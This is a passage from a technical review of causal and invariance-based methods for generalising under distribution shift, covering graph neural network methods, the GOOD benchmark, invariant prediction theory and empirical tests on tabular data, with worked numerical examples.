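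DIR's improvement disappeared when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment. It scored 58.7% at b = 1/3, 48.7% at 0.6 and 41.9% at 0.9, lower than ordinary training each time, though its results varied greatly between runs. Their own method, CIGA, looks for the subgraph that graphs with the same label have most in common. It scored 77.3%, 69.3% and 63.4% at the same values of b. CIGA assumes that C is at least as closely tied to the label as S. In the later experiments with three classes, when S was more closely tied to the label than C (0.9 against 0.8), CIGA scored only 57.9%.

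The 2023 study introduced GALA to handle both situations. GALA first trains an ordinary network as an assistant, then separates the training graphs the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. If the assistant has learned a shortcut, the shortcut should hold in the first group and fail in the second. GALA then looks for the subgraph that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. GALA scored 76.4% in the test where CIGA scored 57.9%.

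### Small gains on molecules

Results on real molecules are much weaker. Chen and colleagues used drug-discovery data in which the test molecules differed from the training molecules in laboratory assay, scaffold (the frame that carries the active groups) or size. The table shows AUROC, here the probability that the model ranks an active molecule above an inactive one. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model to find features from which a single predictor is optimal in every environment.

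| What changed | Ordinary training | IRM | DIR | CIGA | Ordinary training, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | 0.718 | 0.721 | 0.683 | 0.732 | 0.856 |
| Scaffold | 0.689 | 0.687 | 0.639 | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Size | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.858 |

Ordinary networks score 0.14 to 0.19 lower under the shifts. CIGA, the best method in the comparison, recovers only 5% to 10% of that drop, and DIR does clearly worse than ordinary training. Nobody knows the true C for these molecules, so the remaining drop could come from shortcuts or from unfamiliar chemistry.

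IRM had little chance to succeed here. It needs training data divided into real environments, but the researchers had no environment labels and divided the data at random, as Wu and colleagues did in their comparisons. Random groups don't differ in how S relates to the label, so IRM can't learn anything by comparing them.

GALA raised the average score over eight datasets from 65.8 to 73.6, but three quarters of that gain came from one artificial dataset of coloured digits converted to graphs, where accuracy rose from 21.6% to 68.9%. On six sets of drug data, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 3.8 points.

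CIGA helped more in a separate test on four sets of molecules and proteins where only the size of the graphs changed. Its simpler version raised the average Matthews correlation, a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, from 0.20 to 0.29. Without the change in size, ordinary training reached 0.35.

### What the GOOD benchmark changes

Studies that use different datasets and shifts are hard to compare. *GOOD* (2022) therefore provides a common benchmark with six datasets for predictions about whole graphs and five for predictions about single nodes. It separates covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the label stays the same, from concept shift, where that relation changes.

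*Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a covariate-shift version of the motif test, in which the training graphs have wheels, trees and ladders as bases and the test graphs have simple paths. The network never saw a path base in training, so it can't have learned a false link between that base and a label. This version tests whether an unfamiliar base confuses the network. Spurious-Motif is closer to a concept shift, because the network has learned a link between base and label that no longer holds in the test graphs.

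On molecules tested against HIV and grouped by size, DIR compared well with other methods under the concept shift but failed under the covariate shift. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) objects that one kind of shift can occur without the other only in synthetic graphs or in real graphs with synthetic features added. Success on GOOD may therefore be weak evidence of how a method handles natural shifts, which usually mix the two.

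### Two methods from 2026

More recent results come from the related task of classifying single nodes in one large graph, such as predicting the topic of each paper in a citation network. This task has no separate subgraph to find, because each node's neighbours have their own neighbours and labels.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CGRL*, compared their method with ten others on three of GOOD's node datasets. The table shows accuracy with a standard graph convolutional network. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, does not use causal ideas. CaNet and CIA-LRA are earlier methods based on causality or invariance.

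| Dataset and what changed | Shift | Ordinary | IRM | Mixup | CaNet | CIA-LRA | CGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, number of links | Covariate | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.9% | 57.4% | 58.4% | 59.7% |
| Cora, number of links | Concept | 60.2% | 61.2% | 63.7% | 60.3% | 63.7% | 65.5% |
| Cora, words | Covariate | 64.8% | 64.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| Cora, words | Concept | 64.3% | 64.4% | 64.5% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 68.2% |
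| CBAS, colour | Covariate | 78.6% | 78.6% | 70.0% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| CBAS, colour | Concept | 82.1% | 81.7% | 65.5% | 83.2% | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| WebKB, university | Covariate | 16.1% | 13.8% | 16.7% | 15.6% | 19.8% | 23.0% |
| WebKB, university | Concept | 27.5% | 27.5% | 30.3% | 26.3% | 36.7% | 39.3% |

CGRL beats ordinary training by 3 to 12 points, so the newest methods do better than the earlier ones. IRM still performs almost the same as ordinary training, even though GOOD divides its data into domains. Mixup beats CaNet on Cora when the number of links changes, so a gain over ordinary training does not by itself show that a method has found causes.

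The choice of network also matters. On a version of Cora with artificially shifted features, CGRL raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 74.3% to 99.1%. Switching to an ordinary graph attention network, without any causal method, raised accuracy to 91.1%, about two thirds of that gain.

Lu and colleagues measured accuracy and the mutual information between the network's internal representation and the labels, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They found that under distribution shift the mutual information often fluctuates during training, and that CGRL usually reduces the fluctuation. A network that steadily relied on a shortcut would also show little fluctuation, so stability is not evidence of causal learning.

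The work assumes a causal graph in which environmental noise affects both the input graph and the label, and one component of the network's representation causes the label. But when the label is a paper's topic, it is fixed before the network processes the paper, and changing the network's activations would not change it. The assumed causal graph motivates the training objective, which pulls nodes of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The accuracy figures support that objective but do not test the causal graph.

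Zhang and Dai (2026), in *SCL-GNN*, do without a causal graph and define spurious correlation by two measurements on the network. One is the statistical dependence between a node's representation and the predicted class scores. The other is the representation's influence on those scores, calculated from gradients. The training penalty is

max(0, dependence − influence)

so it applies to information that correlates with the prediction but has little influence on it. The assumption that such information is spurious is doubtful. If a network relied heavily on a misleading feature, both numbers would be high and the penalty could be zero, although this is the case that does most harm.

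SCL-GNN nevertheless did well in the experiments. After training on papers up to 2016, it classified papers from 2019 and 2020 with 60.9% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for CaNet. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training, so the gain over that is unclear. Zhang and Dai also added known spurious features to some datasets and found that the trained network gave them a lower median weight than the original features. This is a more direct check than accuracy, though a few spurious features could still have large weights even if the median is low.

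### Why the two parts can be exchanged

Chen and colleagues proved a limit that applies even to a perfect algorithm when graphs are made of two parts. Suppose two laboratories supply equal numbers of graphs. The house is the causal part and agrees with the label 80% of the time in both laboratories. The grid agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first laboratory and 70% in the second. If each graph is marked with its laboratory, the house can be identified as the part with the stable relation to the label. If someone pools the graphs without recording which laboratory each came from, both parts agree with the label 80% of the time, so these rates no longer show which part is causal.

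If the two parts swap roles, the grid is the causal part, at 80% in both laboratories, and the house varies between 90% and 70%. The pooled data have exactly the same distribution as before. An algorithm given only these data must treat both situations alike, so it picks the wrong part in at least one. Methods that try to infer the missing environment labels face the same problem.

Environment labels help only if the misleading subgraph's relation to the class label differs between environments. If the grid matched the class label equally often in both laboratories, its relation to that label would look as stable as the house's.

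Chen and colleagues add two conditions to make the problem solvable without environment labels. The relation between the spurious part and the label must vary between environments, and the two parts must not predict the label equally well. These conditions rule out the example above, but not every case in which the causal and spurious parts could be swapped. For example, the house might agree with the label in 80% of the pooled data and the grid in 90%. The house could be the causal part, agreeing 80% of the time in both laboratories, while the grid agrees 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other. The grid could also be the causal part, at 90% in both, with the house at 85% and 75%. Both situations meet the two conditions and produce the same pooled data.

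The proof that GALA finds the causal part also assumes that the assistant's division of the graphs breaks the link between the spurious parts of the two groups. Since the data are identical in both situations, this assumption can't hold in both, and the data don't show where it holds. A chemist could find out by putting the same group of atoms on a different scaffold and measuring the new molecule's activity.

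## When causal features help under distribution shift

Methods that try to isolate the causal part of a molecule rest on the general argument that a predictor using only the causes of an outcome should keep working when the rest of the system changes, because those causes still produce the outcome in the same way. The argument is correct when its assumptions hold, but on 16 real datasets, predictors that used only likely causes did worse in new conditions than predictors that used every available input.

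### Why causes are the safe choice

If interventions can change any part of a system except the equation for the outcome Y, and no hidden variable affects both Y and its recorded causes, then the distribution of Y given its direct causes stays the same. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this property to search for causes. The method collects all the models that predict equally well in every experimental setting, and the causal model should be among them.

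In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) study how to predict a target Y in a new domain using data from several others, such as hospitals or regions. They call a set of inputs invariant if the distribution of Y given those inputs is the same in every domain, and they assume that Y is a weighted sum of the invariant inputs plus noise of variance σ². Under these assumptions, they prove that predicting from the invariant inputs alone gives the smallest possible worst-case squared error in a new domain.

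The predictor that uses the invariant set has an error of σ² in every domain. In one possible new domain, all the other inputs are pure noise, so no predictor can have an error below σ². Therefore, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the invariant one.

The direct causes form an invariant set as long as nobody intervenes on the outcome, but a larger set may also qualify. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different in the two populations, so its link to the disease changes. If another symptom looks the same in both, a doctor can safely use it alongside the causes to predict more accurately.

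Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore test every subset of inputs, keep those whose prediction errors have the same distribution in all training domains, and choose the most accurate subset. The method of Peters and colleagues keeps only the inputs that all the accepted subsets share. This suits a search for causes but can be useless for prediction. If the training domains are identical, even the empty set is accepted, so the accepted subsets have no inputs in common and the method uses none. Both methods can check invariance only across the training domains, so relying on it in a new domain requires assuming that it holds there too.

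### How large the shift has to be

Let X be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting illness, and S the result of a blood test:

Y = X + n

S = Y + m

X, n and m are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting Y from its cause X alone gives an error of 1. The best predictor from both inputs is X + 0.5(S − X), because S − X equals n + m and half of that is the best estimate of n. This reduces the error to 0.5. The table shows how both predictors perform, without retraining, when one part of the system changes.

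| Change after training | Error using X | Error using X and S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance of X rises to 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance of m rises to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of m rises to 9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Test stops responding to the illness: S = m | 1 | 1.5 |
| Test result changes sign: S = −Y + m | 1 | 3.5 |
| Toxin becomes twice as harmful: Y = 2X + n | 2 | 0.75 |

If the variance of m becomes v, the predictor that uses both inputs has an error of 0.25 + 0.25v. The causal predictor has a lower error only when v exceeds 3, so ignoring the test helps only if the test becomes much noisier.

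The same is true if the test becomes less sensitive. With S = γY + m, the error is 1.5 − 1.5γ + 0.5γ², which stays below 1 until γ falls from 1 to about 0.38. The test can lose 60% of its response to the illness and still be worth using. (An increase in γ does harm only above 2.62.)

If γ varies across many new domains around its training value of 1, with variance s², the non-causal predictor's average error is 0.5 + 0.5s², so the causal predictor has lower average error only if s² exceeds 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. If the coefficient averages zero across domains, the causal predictor is never worse on average than one that pools all the inputs. If the average isn't zero, the coefficient has to vary enough between domains for this to hold.

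In the last row of the table, the outcome's own equation changes, which violates the theorem's condition. The causal predictor still applies the toxin's old effect, while the blood test reflects how ill the patient is. The blood test, an effect of the outcome, is therefore the safer input under this kind of shift.

### Sixteen tests on tabular data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the argument on tables of survey, medical and school records. Each of the 16 tasks was to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has diabetes. Each dataset had a built-in division into domains, and they trained models on some domains and tested them on others.

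They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The wider "arguably causal" group also included features that plausibly but not certainly affect the outcome, or that the outcome may also affect. For diabetes, the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal, meaning an effect of the outcome.

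| Task | Domains differ in | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Income | Region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Voting | Region | 54 | 36 | 8 |

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison, including boosted decision trees, MLPs and transformers for tabular data. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in the training domains and the new ones, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with the causal features came last. The causal models also showed no smaller drop in accuracy when they moved to a new domain, and in seven tasks the drop was significantly smaller for the models with all features.

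In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Eight tasks had enough domains to apply IRM and four other causally motivated methods, which did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

Some mistakes in sorting the features are likely, so Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Some subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill the question tests, which is plainly a cause of the answer. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this. The new schools may teach different skills, in which case a model would have learned little or nothing about their skill labels.

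However, the causal sets were very small. For predicting deaths in hospital, models using five causal features were compared with models using all 7,491 features. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. The theorem guarantees the smallest worst-case error only for a predictor that has all the direct causes, so it does not apply to models given a handful of undisputed ones.

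### Disputes about the features and the shifts

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of the tasks in which the causal models had fallen furthest behind. Many supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth as predictors of income, had the least stable relation to the outcome, while many non-causal features had hardly changed. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt had either mislabelled features or missed hidden confounders.

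A third explanation is possible because they looked at the features one at a time. Suppose Y = A + B in every region, but A and B are independent in one region and rise together in another. The slope of Y on A alone then differs between the regions, although A is a cause of Y and the equation for Y is the same in both.

Some of the instability also comes from how the tasks define their domains. In the insurance task, the domains are people with and without a disability, and the causal features include difficulties with seeing, hearing and thinking. People without a disability have none of these difficulties, so these features never vary in that domain. Disability can also directly affect whether someone qualifies for public insurance, just as body weight affects blood pressure. When a cause of the outcome separates the domains, a model trained in one domain can't learn its effect, and the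 remaining causes may not have a stable relation to the outcome.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which causal features win:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

They call x the causal feature and r the non-causal ones, and they change s from 1 in training to −1 in testing. Suppose b·r and the noise each have variance 1 and x is independent of both. The model with all features then has an error of 1 before the change and 5 after it, while the model with x alone has an error of 2 both times. But r appears in the equation that produces y, so in a structural causal model r would be a cause of y, and changing s would change the mechanism that produces y. The simulation therefore illustrates the danger of relying on inputs whose relationship to y is unstable, whether or not they are causes.

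According to Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, the non-causal features help because they reveal hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. A simpler case, with a hidden cause that affects only the outcome and a recorded proxy, shows how this works:

Y = X + U + n

W = U + k

U is the hidden cause, and W does not affect Y. All the variables on the right have mean 0 and variance 1 in training. Predicting from X alone gives an error of 2, and adding 0.5W reduces it to 1.5. If the average of U rises to 3 in a new domain, the errors become 11 and 3.75. The non-causal input W therefore reduces the error by 7.25 after the shift, compared with 0.5 before it. The first of the two rivers was useful in the same way when the hidden rainfall became more variable.

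*When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation of this work, compares several training methods on Nastl and Hardt's three kinds of feature sets. Group DRO minimizes the error in the worst training group, and VREx penalizes differences in error between domains. The table shows accuracy in new domains.

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
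| MLP | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Moving from the causal to the arguably causal features adds between 2 and 7 points of accuracy, which is most of the improvement. Adding the remaining features changes accuracy by less than 2 points, and lowers it for three of the five methods. Much of the causal sets' disadvantage may therefore come from omitting real causes rather than non-causal features.

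The size and kind of the shift matter too. Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a benchmark can test causal features properly only if the misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. On such benchmarks, higher accuracy in the training domain does not reliably mean higher accuracy in the new one. This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's simulations, in which using all features worked best unless a strong shift affected only the anti-causal ones. Their results on real data suggest that such shifts are uncommon in ordinary tabular data, but not that causal features would fail if one occurred.

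### Choosing with a few examples from the new domain

An analyst with a few labelled cases from the new domain does not have to decide in advance which inputs to use. Kostin and colleagues study this situation for linear regression. The analyst uses causal knowledge to list several sets of inputs that might be invariant, trains one predictor on each set using plentiful old data, and uses the new cases to choose or combine the predictors.

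Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new cases needed to match the best predictor is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between that predictor and the others in the new domain. The result assumes that there is enough old data and that the input distribution changes only to a limited extent. With far fewer new cases, no method can reliably match the best predictor. Simple cross-validation, which compares the predictors' errors on held-out cases, may need a number proportional to 1/Δ².

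In the blood-test example, the two predictors differ by 2.5 when the test result changes sign. If the variance of m rises only to 3.2, they differ by 0.05. Telling them apart then takes about 50 times as many cases, but choosing the wrong one increases the error by only 5%. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful and easiest to exploit when the shift is large.

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariant methods often lose to ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. The training domains may not reveal which set of features is invariant, and even the right set may predict poorly in the domain where someone uses it. A method that guards against every possible change gives up accuracy to protect against changes that may never happen.

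### What an agent must know to handle every shift

The invariance argument starts from causal knowledge and derives robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result in the opposite direction. They consider an agent that makes a decision, such as a prediction, and receives a payoff. Its regret is the difference between the expected payoff of the best possible decision and that of its own. They make four main assumptions:

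- The decision does not affect the environment, as when a forecast has no influence on the weather.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.
- It has low regret after every local intervention on any variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of such interventions. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it without regard to the others.

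The environment must include all common causes, though the agent does not have to observe them. For almost all tasks of this kind, the decisions of an agent with zero regret determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

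The proof recovers the causal model by finding when the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must predict whether a river will flood, and every correct answer earns the same payoff. Engineers choose at random between two actions. With probability q they open a dam upstream, which causes a flood with an unknown probability p, and otherwise they close a barrier that prevents any flood. The agent knows q but not which action was chosen. It should predict a flood when q × p exceeds 0.5, so if it starts doing so at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. Repeating the test with the dam closed gives the probability of a flood in that case, though if that probability is below 0.5, the engineers must replace the barrier with an action that guarantees a flood. Comparing the two probabilities shows whether the dam affects the river.

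Low regret is a stricter requirement than low worst-case error. When the blood test changes sign, the causal predictor's error stays at 1, but an agent that knows about the change could predict X + 0.5(−S − X) and reduce the error to 0.5. The agent must know how the illness affects the test, while the causal predictor requires only the equation for the illness.

The theorem assumes an agent that already copes with an enormous range of interventions, so it does not show that ordinary training produces a causal model. A network that forecasts recorded data well need not be such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. Records of the two rivers that leave out the rain fit two different causal systems, so a network trained on those records alone cannot have low regret in both. "Learned" here means that someone who could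 observe the agent's decisions under all these interventions could work out the model, not that the network stores it in a recognizable form.

### Causes and the best inputs for a forecast

Forecasters rarely face exactly the same situation as in the blood test, because past inputs cannot include effects of the outcome. Their useful non-causal inputs are mostly proxies for causes that were recorded poorly or not at all. *Causal Local States* (Braun, Fischbach and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a system that has the same delays as the two rivers. In that system, a method that correctly finds no arrow from the first series to the second would discard information that improves the forecast.

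Such a proxy can still improve forecasts after a large shift. Suppose the first river's response to rain falls to a fraction γ of its original size, so that X(t) = γZ(t−1) + e(t). The old forecast of 0.5 × X(t−1) then has an error of (1 − 0.5γ)² + 1.25. This stays below 2, the error from ignoring the first river, as long as γ is above about 0.27.

Even without hidden variables, the true graph may not give the best forecasts from limited data. In theory, a forecaster needs only the direct causes, but it has to estimate the effect of each one. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, estimating one more coefficient adds about 0.01 to the expected squared error. Leaving out an independent cause with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.05 adds only 0.0025, so the forecast is better without it. Braun and colleagues make the related point that a missing arrow can matter a lot or hardly at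 all. If several causes are highly correlated, for example, one of them provides nearly all the information in the others.

One method chooses the inputs for each series by forecast error. On Lorenz-96 with 40 variables, it found all three neighbours that affect each variable but also kept about five others. Its forecasts stayed accurate for 5.3 Lyapunov times (a unit based on how fast small errors grow), compared with 5.2 when the same model was given the true graph. Both figures varied by more than 0.6 between simulations, so the extra inputs did no harm, but the 0.1 difference is not clear evidence that they helped.

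Some of the extra inputs may also be real causes at the data's sampling interval. The equation gives the effect of each variable at a single instant, but the records are 0.05 time units apart, which is long enough for a change to begin passing from one variable through a second to a third. Variables two links away are at most four places from the target, and 93% of the extra inputs were within that distance.

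In a simulation of the British power grid, leaving out causes made forecasts inaccurate sooner. One version of the forecaster stayed accurate for a median of 601 steps with the true graph, but only 140 with the graph it had inferred, which missed 18% of the real connections. Another version, whose equations matched the grid's physics more closely, missed only 4% and forecast about as well as it did with the true graph. Extra inputs did little harm to forecasts on Lorenz-96, so when it is unclear whether an input is a cause, it may often be better to keep it.

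That advice applies to conditions like those in training, since Braun and colleagues tested each model on the system that had produced its training data. Evidence from records that changed over time is more mixed. For example, the LSTM that Bohl and colleagues tested on rivers lost the most accuracy under warming but remained the most accurate model. Nastl and Hardt describe a 2019 study of hospital records, in which Nestor and colleagues trained models on data from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital replaced its information system in 2008, models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate, while models whose inputs grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity stayed surprisingly accurate.

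Nastl and Hardt suggest that this could support causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. But the grouping mainly ensured that each input kept its meaning when the software changed, which would help a model predict from symptoms as much as from causes.
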